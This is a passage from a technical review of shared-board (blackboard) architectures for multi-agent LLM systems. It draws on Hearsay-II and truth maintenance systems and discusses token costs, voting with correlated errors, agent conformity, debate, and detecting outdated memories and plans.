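| HotpotQA: score out of 100 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 |
| ALFWorld: tokens | 6,820 | 5,120 | 4,300 |
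| ALFWorld: success rate | 59.1% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| WebShop: tokens | 9,780 | 7,120 | 5,910 |
| WebShop: score out of 1 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.653 |

On average, learned selection used 35 percent fewer tokens and 38 percent less time than using the full record. Fixed rules saved about 25 percent of the tokens and needed no training. Learned selection also brought a larger gain in accuracy, but its model had been trained on earlier runs of the same kinds of task with the same roles. A team starting on a new kind of work would not have those runs.

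Scores rose as the agents read less, which suggests that irrelevant entries distracted the models as well as costing money. The PatchBoard tests support this. Of the three limits tested on how much each worker read (1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters), the 1,000-character limit gave the best combination of success and cost.

Restricting what an agent sees may hurt a weaker model more than a stronger one. In *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, Bai and Cai (2026) ran 46 short tasks, showing the agent either the whole shared state or only the fields its step required. With GPT-5-mini, the restricted view used 11 to 13 percent fewer tokens, and content quality stayed the same. With Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, the quality score fell from 0.86 to 0.84, mainly because the answers left out more of the required information. The token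 savings were small partly because the prompts were short, at 800 to 1,000 tokens.

A restricted view can also lead an agent to propose a change that makes sense in the part of the board it sees but conflicts with another part. In Bai and Cai's design, as in PatchBoard, a program with access to the whole state therefore checks each patch before accepting it. The program detects only broken rules, so it will accept a wrong value if the rules permit it.

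### Prompt caching

Model providers offer another way to lower the cost of repeated reading, called prompt caching. The provider keeps its computation for the beginning of a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses that computation and charges less for that part, about a tenth of the normal price according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). The saving ends at the first difference, even if everything after it is identical.

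*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of caching on agents that searched the web to answer research questions. Caching cut the cost by 41 to 80 percent, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from caching the fixed 10,000-token instructions at the start of every prompt. Also caching the growing record of searches changed the cost little further, and with GPT-4o it slightly delayed the start of the answer. Each session had only one agent, so the results do not show how well caching works for a shared board.

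A board to which agents only add text suits caching in principle, because its old contents stay the same. In the ten-round example, suppose that each agent has its own cache, and that an entry is billed at full price the first time an agent reads it and at a tenth of that price each time the same agent rereads it. The table gives the cost as an equivalent number of full-price tokens. It excludes the tokens that the agents and the summariser write and any charge for storing the cache.

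| Arrangement | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Whole board, no caching | 562,500 | 562,500 |
| Whole board, with caching | 562,500 | 157,500 |
| Summary of 2,000 tokens, no caching | 128,500 | 128,500 |

Caching brings the price of the whole board close to that of the summary without losing detail. But the agents still have to find what they need among up to 22,500 tokens, and caching doesn't reduce the space those tokens take up in the context window.

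Caching is also difficult to combine with the other methods. A new summary or selection of entries changes the text, so the provider has to process it again at full price. Deleting an early message, as the LbMAS cleaner does, has the same effect on everything after it. To preserve the cache, an agent would have to leave a mistaken entry in place and add a correction at the end, so later readers would see both.

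## How conflicting hypotheses are held and weighed

When Hearsay-II found incompatible answers, it kept them all on the board, which Lesser and Erman describe as one of the two main ideas behind the board's structure. This let it avoid backtracking, in which a program picks one answer and, if that turns out to be wrong, undoes whatever it built on it and may have to repeat work that it threw away. Because Hearsay-II kept rival answers, it needed a way to compare them. LLM agents need one too, with the added difficulty that an agent may change its own answer after reading a rival one.

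### How alternatives multiply

Erman and colleagues describe a listener who cannot tell whether a speaker said "till" or "tell" in one place, and "brings" or "rings" in another. With "Bob" in between, there are four possible phrases:

- till Bob rings
- tell Bob rings
- till Bob brings
- tell Bob brings

"Till" and "tell" are rivals because they are on the same level and overlap in time. "Tell" and "rings" cover different times, so one phrase can contain both.

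The board needs five word entries to represent these four phrases, and the gap widens quickly in longer sentences. Seven word positions with three candidates each need 21 entries but allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sentences. Hearsay-II stored each word once, let several phrases link to it, and built a longer phrase only when the scheduler selected that step. The grammar then ruled out most combinations.

When VERIFY checked for a word after a phrase, it had a rough start time for the word but had to estimate the end time. Sometimes several end times were plausible, so the board held competing versions of the same word.

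A system that holds conflicting hypotheses has to decide how many to keep. HARPY, a speech recognition program that Carnegie-Mellon developed alongside Hearsay-II, had no blackboard but used a simple rule to decide. It worked through the recording from left to right and dropped every partial sentence whose score fell more than a set distance below the best one. This left few candidates where the sound was clear and many where it was ambiguous. A fixed quota, such as the best ten, would have kept too many in the clear places and might have dropped the right one in the ambiguous places.

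### Credibility ratings

Hearsay-II's developers assumed that the correct interpretation would be the one most consistent with the recording. A hypothesis therefore became more credible if it fitted well with others. For example, if a word was clearly an adjective, the next word was more likely to be a noun. Support also passed between levels, so a word could gain credibility from the syllables below it and from a phrase above it that needed the word.

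The RPOL module turned this support into numbers. In the January 1976 version, it ran whenever a module created a hypothesis, linked two hypotheses or changed a rating. It calculated each rating from values the modules had set and the ratings of linked hypotheses, so a change could spread to other ratings. In the September version, existing ratings no longer changed.

Erman and colleagues describe the 0-to-100 scale as arbitrary and the methods for combining ratings as ad hoc. In their Feigenbaum example, most phrase ratings are close to the average of the parts' ratings, weighted by duration. FEIGENBAUM, rated 80, and AND FELDMAN, rated 90, were about equally long and formed a phrase rated 85. The same calculation for ARE and ANY gives 82, but the published rating is 86.

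An average measures how well a phrase's words match the sound overall, not the probability that the phrase is right. The developers found that a merged phrase was more credible than either of its parts, because two wrong phrases seldom fit together. The ratings did not reflect this. When ARE ANY (rated 86) merged with BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN (rated 84), the resulting sentence was rated 85. The scheduler partly compensated by also giving priority to longer phrases.

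HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), the speech program from Bolt Beranek and Newman, used Bayes' theorem to combine its modules' ratings. Its developers first ran each module on test data to find out what its scores meant. For example, if a module gives scores around 80 to correct words four times as often as to wrong ones, a score of 80 multiplies the odds that a word is correct by four. If another module's score doubles those odds, and the two modules' errors are independent, even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

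This calibration made it easier to add or change modules. A new module could use any scale, because the test data showed how much weight to give its scores. Without calibration, hypotheses from a module that scored everything ten points too high could be chosen over better ones. But developers need test data with known answers, and they have to repeat the calibration whenever a module changes.

### Specialists and separate contexts

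Keeping competing hypotheses on the board was also meant to let the system call a specialist module to settle a particular conflict. For example, Lesser and Erman note that "sit" and "split" sound so alike that a general word-matching module may rate them almost equally. A specialist could examine only the part of the recording where the two words differ. Hearsay-II never used such a module. Lesser and Erman suggest that speech recognition may not have needed one, but they think a more important reason was that modules could not easily compare two networks of linked entries on the board.

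Hearsay-III, the general-purpose successor to Hearsay-II, represented an unresolved conflict as a separate entry called a choice set. The entry stood in for the eventual answer, so other modules could build on it before the conflict was resolved. The alternatives could be existing entries or the output of a program that generated them on demand. A module could later select one permanently or select one while keeping the others available.

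Balzer and colleagues illustrate this with SAFE, a program that turned informal descriptions of software into formal specifications. One input was "Send an acknowledgment to the imp and pass the message on to the host." This could mean doing the two actions in sequence or in parallel. Either reading would go in the same place in the specification, so a choice set could fill that place.

Another sentence, "After receiving the message, the imp passes it to the host", had two readings that belonged in different places, one as a step in an existing procedure and the other as a separate rule that would apply whenever a message arrived. Hearsay-III put such readings in separate contexts, which were alternative versions of the board. Both contexts inherited everything on the common board, but work done in one did not appear in the other.

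If a context broke a rule, for instance by combining two incompatible entries, the system marked it as poisoned. Ordinary modules then had to wait while special modules tried to diagnose and repair the problem. By 1980, the developers had tested Hearsay-III only on two small puzzles, so there was little evidence of how well contexts worked on larger problems. LLM agents can similarly use branches in a code repository to develop two alternatives without mixing them.

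### Why independence matters

Suppose two answers, A and B, start out equally likely. A source then favours A, and it is three times as likely to do so when A is right as when B is right. The odds on A become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If two more sources of the same quality also favour A, and all three make their mistakes independently, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. If those two only copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

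The board shows three entries in favour of A in both cases, so a reader can tell the cases apart only by knowing where the entries came from.

Hearsay-II's modules were not fully independent. MOW and VERIFY both used the WIZARD procedure to match words to the same segments of sound, so if SEG had mislabelled a segment, both were likely to make the same mistake. But when VERIFY found a predicted word already on the blackboard, it reused that entry with its existing rating, so the same acoustic evidence did not count twice. The grammar was a more independent check because it did not depend on the recording.

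### Voting among LLM agents

LbMAS has a conflict-resolver agent to handle contradictions, but Han and Zhang did not run the system without it, so its effect is unknown. The final answer comes from either a decider agent or a vote. In the vote, every agent gives an answer, and the system picks the one with the highest total similarity to the others. The two methods were almost equally accurate, averaging 81.68 and 81.65 percent over six benchmarks.

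All agents agreed on 89.8 percent of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the vote was right on 85.2 percent, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 4.6 percent of questions. On the MATH benchmark, they all agreed on only 29.4 percent of questions, yet the vote was right on 72.6 percent. The agreement rate was thus a poor guide to accuracy. The votes were also not independent, because all the agents had read the same board.

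Voting can work well when agents answer separately. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. Voting helped because different attempts made different errors.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40 percent of attempts and spreads the rest over dozens of wrong answers. Across many attempts, the right answer will be the most common, so a vote will choose it. If the other 60 percent of attempts all give the same wrong answer, a vote will almost always fail, even though a single attempt would be right 40 percent of the time.

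A standard formula estimates how much shared errors reduce the value of a vote. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* votes are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. The share of correct votes then varies by chance as much as it would with that smaller number of independent voters. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so beyond a certain point extra voters add almost nothing.

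| Error correlation | Source of the figure | Value of 8 votes | Value of 30 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 8 | 30 | None |
| 0.3 | Illustration | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.53 | Samples of one model, lowest measured | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.59 | Different models estimating quantities | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.97 | Samples of one model, highest measured | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

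*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) provides the illustration, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) provides the range for samples of one model. The figure for different models comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Thirty answers from a typical model in that experiment were equivalent to only 1.08 independent answers.

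The experiment with estimates also shows why asking the same model again helps so little. Each model had a typical error on each question, and its answers scattered around that error. The scatter was practically uncorrelated, so averaging many answers removed it, but the typical error remained however many times the researchers asked.

Giving each agent a different role or method may not solve the problem. *Model Capability Dominates* describes trying this in a mathematics competition, with some copies of a model instructed to start with small cases and others to work backwards. No change to the prompts moved the score by more than about two points, while replacing the model with a larger one raised it from 31.0 to 39.3.

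Using different models helps more, but they can still make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting did not always select that answer.

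It is not clear that combining models from different families is safer. In the experiment with estimates, pairs of models from the same family did not clearly share more errors than other pairs. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers models that interpret images, assumes that models from the same family do share more errors and proposes counting each family as one voter. Developers can check whether their models share errors by comparing the models' errors on questions with known answers, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) does for models that judge other models' work.

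Designers also have to weigh independence against accuracy. LbMAS scored 72.8 percent on MATH with its usual mixture of Llama and Qwen agents, and 78.6 percent with only Qwen agents, which were better at mathematics.

### When agents read one another's answers

A shared board can create further correlation, because agents may adopt answers they find there. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how often this happens. They gave four small open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw six simulated peers' answers without any reasons, and then answered again.

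In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the same answer, either right or wrong. The table shows how often a model abandoned a correct answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Correct answer abandoned: mixed peers | Correct answer abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answer corrected: mixed peers | Wrong answer corrected: all peers right |
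|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Peers who all agreed on a wrong answer raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 points, while peers who all agreed on the right answer raised the rate of corrections by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The baseline also exaggerates the difference, because it already had three peers supporting the right answer and at most one supporting any particular wrong answer. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong.

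Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 13.3 percent of trials, or 6.7 percent when they had to reason step by step first. The two experiments used different models, questions and prompts, so their rates are not directly comparable. Larger models and models that were confident in their first answer conform less, according to a summary of earlier research in *CONCAT* (2026).

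Soffer and colleagues also found that group labels on the peers changed the rate. It rose to 16.7 percent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect. An author's name on a board entry, which helps people trace errors, may therefore change how much weight other agents give the entry.

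Adding one peer with the correct answer did not help. If that peer belonged to the same group as the model and the wrong majority, conformity was 16.4 percent, almost the same as without the peer. If the peer belonged to the other group, conformity rose to 21.4 percent. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments with people, one correct peer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. A critic agent that posts a correct objection may have less influence than a human dissenter.

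A system can reduce the problem by collecting each agent's answer before the agent reads the board. Agents may still change their minds later, as the models in Qu and colleagues' experiment did, but the system will have their original answers, so it can count them and check whether discussion made the answers better or worse.

### The case for debate and the replies to it

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasoning. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an influential 2023 design by Du and colleagues, in which typically three copies of a model answer separately, then read one another's responses and revise their own over two rounds. The results improved with more agents and more rounds. Unlike a vote, which can only choose among existing answers, a debate lets an agent use another's argument to reach a new one.

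In a more adversarial approach, Liang and colleagues told two models to disagree and a third to judge their debate. They argued that a model that is confident in a wrong answer rarely corrects it by reflecting alone, so it needs an opponent. On arithmetic questions with counter-intuitive answers, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, from 26 to 37 percent. The stronger GPT-4 got 51 percent without debate. However, adding more debaters made the results worse, and the judge favoured debaters built on its own model.

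Later comparisons were less favourable. Han and Zhang tested Liang and colleagues' debate method against single models that reasoned step by step. Over six benchmarks, Qwen alone averaged 80.1 percent and Llama alone 74.6. The debate method, whose agents used a random mixture of the two, averaged 77.0, slightly below the two models' average of 77.3. ChatEval, another debate system, averaged 80.6 with the same mixture, only 0.5 points above Qwen alone.

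Critics of debate can also point to shared errors and conformity. Copies of one model may find the same bad argument convincing, and agreement after several rounds may only mean that some agents gave in. Supporters can reply that the simulated peers in the conformity experiments gave no reasons, and that a model shown only six answers has little else to go on. Debate gives the model arguments it can check. How much this helps depends on whether the model checks them or is simply persuaded by them.

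Checking the point where two arguments diverge is close to what the "sit" and "split" specialist was supposed to do. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes such a method, which examines the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. An outside test is better still, where one exists. If two agents disagree about what a program does, running it gives evidence that does not depend on either agent's model.

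### Stated confidence and the Black–Litterman formula

An LLM agent can attach a confidence to its answer, as Hearsay-II's modules did, but the number may be poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are not right 80 percent of the time. Discussion can raise an agent's confidence without giving it better evidence. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that considered a question about spider behaviour. Four began with the right answer, and all seven initially stated a confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. After three rounds they had settled on the wrong answer, and one agent that had switched stated a confidence of 0.80.

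That is a single case, and confidence does not always rise this way. The models in Qu and colleagues' experiment were slightly less confident after giving in to unanimous peers than after changing their answers when peers were divided. Neither result measures calibration, which would require comparing stated confidence with accuracy over many answers. A developer with such data could replace each agent's stated confidence with its past success rate, as HWIM's developers did.

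*RAPTOR*, by Almon, Caliboso and colleagues, instead uses the Black–Litterman formula from finance, which combines an investor's views with the returns that market prices imply. Its agents pick shares for an investment portfolio and post typed messages on a blackboard. For each company, one agent argues for buying and another against, and a manager agent turns the debate into a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. After a second debate about risk, a program feeds the result into the formula.

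The program treats "buy" as a forecast of a 2 percent annual return, "hold" as 0 and "sell" as −2 percent. If *m* is the return implied by the market and *v* is the agents' forecast, then the formula for one share, ignoring its links with other shares, is

(*m*/*s* + *v*/*u*) / (1/*s* + 1/*u*),

where *s* is the uncertainty of the market estimate and *u* that of the forecast. Almon and colleagues set *u* to half of *s* for every share, which reduces the formula to (*m* + 2*v*)/3. The agents' forecast therefore always counts twice as much as the market estimate, even if the agents said that they were unsure.

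Because the forecasts are fixed, a "buy" recommendation can also make a share look worse than it would have without the agents' advice. If the market implies a return of 6 percent, "buy" lowers the estimate to 3.3 percent, "hold" to 2 percent and "sell" to 0.7 percent. The three recommendations stay in the right order for any one share.

In a simulation covering eight months of 2025, the portfolio gained 13.4 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for the S&P 500 share index. Almon and colleagues did not report results for the same agents without the formula, so it is unclear whether the formula helped. The formula also does not resolve the agents' disagreements, because the debates have already reduced their views to one recommendation per share.

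Almon and colleagues also assume that errors in the forecasts for different shares are independent. That is doubtful if the same model produces all the forecasts, because a model that is too optimistic about one company may be too optimistic about many. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a shared bias even among different models that gave trading signals without communicating. Almon and colleagues plan to estimate correlations between errors. They also plan to give a forecast more weight when the agents agreed on it in debate, but this could add weight to forecasts that agents agreed on only out of conformity.

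## How conclusions are withdrawn when their grounds change

A system that has settled on one of several rival answers may have to reopen the question if the evidence for that answer changes. Suppose an agent notes on a shared board that a web service returns its times in UTC. A second agent reads this and adds that the times need no conversion. A third reads the second note and writes code that copies the times straight into a database. A week later, someone finds that the service returns local time and corrects the first note. The second note and the code stay unchanged, and nothing on the board shows that they are no longer supported.

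### Revision in Hearsay-II

Erman and Lesser wanted other modules to correct an error as soon as possible to limit its consequences. The automatic re-rating of January 1976 helped because doubts about a word carried over to the phrases built on it. The September version dropped this re-rating, so a module that reached a different judgement could only add another hypothesis.

That was tolerable because the input was a fixed recording a few seconds long, so any hypothesis that was wrong had been wrong from the start. A phrase built on a bad word also competed with other phrases for the same stretch of sound, and STOP chose one sentence at the end. SEMANT used only that sentence, so errors left on the board did no further harm.

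A store that agents use for weeks lacks these protections. A note that was correct when an agent wrote it can become false because the service it describes has changed. There may be no competing entry, and agents act on what they find without waiting for a final selection. The old note also keeps turning up in searches because it is still about the right subject.

### Doyle's justifications

A truth maintenance system is a program that records which conclusions rest on which assumptions, so that when an assumption is withdrawn, the conclusions that depend on it can be withdrawn too. Doyle published an influential design in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes that design and proposes an alternative. In both, a separate problem solver draws conclusions and reports each one, with its grounds, to the truth maintenance system, which works out which conclusions still stand.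 The truth maintenance system treats each entry as a symbol and doesn't interpret it, so it needs no information about time zones to handle the example above.

In Doyle's design, every entry is either "in", meaning the system currently believes it, or "out". A justification lists other entries that must be in for the conclusion to hold, and sometimes entries that must be out. An entry is in if at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and entries cannot support one another in a circle.

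| Entry | Justification |
|---|---|
| 1. The service returns UTC | Holds as long as entry 5 is out |
| 2. The database stores UTC | Holds without further grounds |
| 3. The times need no conversion | Entries 1 and 2 are in |
| 4. The code copies the times unchanged | Entry 3 is in |
| 5. The service returns local time | None yet |

At first, entries 1 to 4 are in. Then an agent tests the service, finds that it returns local time and reports the test as a justification for entry 5. Entry 5 comes in, so entry 1 goes out. Entry 3 depended on entry 1, so it goes out too, followed by entry 4. Entry 2 stays in.

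"Out" means only that the system no longer has a reason to believe that the times need no conversion, not that it has a reason to believe they need one. If an agent had also reported that a software library converts all incoming times to UTC, entry 3 would have had a second justification, and it would have stayed in along with the code. Deleting everything that depended on entry 1 would then have removed both, even though they were still justified.

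The system keeps the entries that go out, together with their justifications. If entry 5 loses its support, entries 1, 3 and 4 come back in without anyone repeating the reasoning. Doyle later pointed out that the method applies to more than beliefs, since it only requires a record of what was computed from what. A piece of code can therefore be an entry, but the system can only mark it as unsupported. An agent or a person still has to rewrite the code and correct the times already in the database.

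### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's design holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer objected that this made it very hard to compare two equally plausible solutions, which a problem solver often needs to do. His system labels each entry with the sets of assumptions from which it follows.

Let U be the assumption that the service returns UTC, L that it returns local time, and D that the database stores UTC. The code that copies the times unchanged has the label {U, D}. A second version, which converts the times first, has the label {L, D}. The system records that U and L contradict each other and rules out any set that contains both. Both versions can stay on the board. To find out what holds if the service returns local time, the system looks for entries with a label set contained in {L, D}.

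If the conversion library gives the first version a second basis, that version's label has two sets, {U, D} and {C, D}, where C is the assumption that the library works. Withdrawing U removes only the first set. This arrangement is closer to Hearsay-II's rival hypotheses than Doyle's is, because the system can work on the alternatives without first choosing between them.

### What the bookkeeping costs

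The records can save a lot of computation. In one of de Kleer's examples, three variables can each be 0 or 1, and each value requires a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which changes the most recent choice first, takes 14. With a record of what each result depends on, the program never repeats a calculation, so it needs only six, one for each value of each variable.

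But maintaining the records also takes work. In Doyle's system, removing one contradiction often produces others, and an entry may switch between in and out many times before the system settles. De Kleer's system avoids most of this but has to maintain the labels. With *n* assumptions there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, about a thousand for ten assumptions and a billion for thirty. The system stores only the smallest sets that support each entry, but there can still be many of them. If a conclusion needs ten intermediate results, and each can rest on either of two separate assumptions, the label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

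De Kleer recommended the design for tasks that require exploring many of the possible solutions, and conceded that it requires extra work when a program needs only one. An agent team deciding whether to trust one note usually needs only one solution, so Doyle's simpler justifications may suit it better.

In *Conversational speech understanding based on cooperative problem solving*, Komatsu, Oohira and Ichikawa (1990) combined a truth maintenance system with a blackboard to interpret conversational speech, which they considered too ambiguous for any single source of knowledge. Each module made its own inferences and put the results on the board. The truth maintenance system automatically kept a reasonably consistent interpretation there, so the modules did not need their own procedures for resolving inconsistencies between their results. Komatsu and colleagues confirmed in computer simulations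 with several speech samples that the approach was feasible.

### Why an LLM agent's grounds are hard to record

A truth maintenance system relies on the problem solver to report the grounds for each conclusion. A classical module could do that because its programmer knew which entries each step used. A language model keeps no record of which entries in its context window affected its output. A developer can ask the agent to list its sources, but the model generates that list like any other text, so it may omit an entry that mattered, include one that did not, or give a reason unrelated to how the model reached its answer. The real ground may not even be on the board. For example, an agent might assume UTC because most of the services in its training data used it.

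The program around the model can record every entry it put in the prompt as grounds for the conclusion. This is safe but imprecise, because a change to any of those entries flags the conclusion. Suppose a prompt contains 40 entries, each with an independent 2 percent chance of changing on a given day. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent. If the conclusion rests on only two of the entries, the chance that it needs review is about 4 percent. Giving each agent only the entries relevant to its task makes the recorded grounds more precise and also saves tokens.

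### Current memory, outdated plan

Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, built a system on records of this kind. In their main example, a planning agent reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4 of the requirement, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and requirement, follows the plan and ships the order. Both entries are the newest available, so a check that each is up to date would find nothing wrong.

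Chen and colleagues distinguish three versions of each input: the one the planner used to derive the plan, the one in the acting agent's local copy, and the one the input's owner currently holds. Each input has a single owner, whose store is authoritative. An action has "observation currency" if the local copy matches the owner's version, and "derivation currency" if the version behind the plan does. In the shipping example, the local copy and the owner's version are both version 4, but the plan came from version 3, so the action has only observation currency. It would have only derivation currency if the agent received a plan based on version 4 while its own copy of the requirement was still version 3.

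Their system, PlanFence, stores links from each plan to the exact versions of its inputs. The application's code records the links, so the model never has to explain what it relied on. The developer decides which actions need protection and which inputs matter to them. Before such an action, PlanFence does the following:

1. It follows the links back from the plan to the relevant inputs, through intermediate entries if necessary. A plan may rest on a review, for example, which in turn rests on a requirement.
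2. It asks each owner for the current version.
3. It allows the action if all three versions match.
4. If they differ, it fetches any newer content it lacks and asks the agent for a new plan.
5. It checks the new plan in the same way and blocks the action if there is still a mismatch, or if a link is missing.

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any check. Only three of the acting agents had an outdated copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original version. In 15 runs, the agent took the wrong action from the old plan even though it had the revised requirement in its memory. Chen and colleagues devised this measure after looking at the runs, so they treat the result as motivation and tested the problem again under controlled conditions.

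One of these tests used S-Bus, an existing program that checks whether the entries an agent read have changed. When the same agent made the plan and carried it out, S-Bus detected all 30 changes. When a second agent inherited the plan and had read only the revised requirement, S-Bus detected none, because it had no record of which versions the first agent had read. Once the researchers supplied that record, it again detected all 30. PlanFence detected 29 of the 30, and the remaining trial timed out while starting up.

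In another test, five agents based on the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B handled reservations, orders and software deployments, and the researchers changed one requirement after the planning stage. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly, as did a system that kept the same links in a central store. A system that only refreshed the agent's memory completed none, but the refresh came too late, after the agent had generated its action. For a fairer comparison, the researchers refreshed the memory before the agent generated its action. The agent then adapted its action in 28 of the 30 tasks, but the system still completed none because an auditing agent later in the workflow had outdated information and undid the correct action.

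The main alternative to checking before each action is to announce every change to every agent. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods by replaying recorded decisions over a simulated mobile connection. PlanFence, which checks before each action, delayed each one by 143 to 237 milliseconds, however often the inputs changed. Announcements caused a delay of 52 milliseconds at the lowest rate of change and 1,196 milliseconds at 64 times that rate. Announcements were therefore the better choice when changes were rarer than actions. For comparison, one call to the model took about 600 milliseconds.

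PlanFence's guarantee covers only the inputs that the developer has declared and the application has recorded. A plan can be bad even when its inputs are current. In a control test with unchanged inputs, two of 30 decisions were wrong. Recorded links alone also do not handle changes that arrive after the check or while the agent is still generating a new plan.

### Tests of outdated memory

PlanFence compares version numbers, so it works only if someone has updated the input. Often the new information is somewhere else, and the agent has to work out that it makes an old entry obsolete. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested this with 400 invented conversation histories between a user and an assistant. In one, the user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, reports a broken leg without ever saying that they have stopped cycling.

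Half the histories contain a direct conflict, in which both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half contain a knock-on conflict, like the broken leg, in which a change to one fact undermines another. Each history is up to 150,000 tokens long and is mostly unrelated conversations.

The researchers asked three kinds of question about each history. For the cyclist, they asked whether the user still cycled to work, which checked the old fact directly. They also requested a bicycle maintenance plan, which assumed the old fact was still true, and a commuting plan for the week, which didn't mention the old fact but depended on the new situation. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for direct conflicts and the second is for knock-on conflicts.

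| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | New situation matters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
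| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may score higher. The differences between the columns are more informative than the totals. Gemini-3.1-pro nearly always recognised a direct conflict when asked about it, but it usually went along with a request that assumed the old fact was still true. Agents on a shared board usually face the second kind of request. An agent that reads "the times need no conversion" and is asked to extend the code has no particular reason to check whether the note still holds.

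LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves information for a model, had more trouble using new information than finding it. For the first two kinds of question, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5 percent of the time. But when a question assumed the old fact was still true, the answer was wrong in 99 percent of the cases where the new evidence was available. LightMem could have corrected the old entry earlier, when it stored the new one. The old entry was among its three closest matches in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update.

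Every history in STALE contains a conflict, so the test does not penalise a system for withdrawing memories that are still valid. Some of the knock-on conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user has moved, but the user could equally be travelling.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, included memories that should be kept. Each of their 100 cases has six old memories and one new piece of evidence. The first memory supports the second, which supports the third. The other three do not depend on any of these, but one is deliberately worded similarly to the first. A system that withdraws whatever resembles the outdated entry would wrongly withdraw that memory too.

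They describe their remedy, also called PACMI, as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language. In their example, an agent has chosen a hotel and then learns that it is sold out on the date in question. A language model compares the new evidence with the old memories and identifies the one it replaces. An ordinary program then follows the links, marking the old memory as superseded, the claim that rested on it as needing verification, and the decision based on that claim as being of historical interest only. The program deletes nothing, because the old memory is still the right answer to a question about the past.

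PACMI got only three of the 300 test questions wrong, fewer than any of the systems Wang and colleagues compared it with. Without the step that follows links, it got 11 wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. However, each case had only seven records and the answering model received five of them, so it often had the relevant change without that step. On a board with thousands of entries, it would receive a much smaller share. The test also supplied the links between the old memories, so it shows that a program can follow links but not that a system can discover them.

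### When to make the correction

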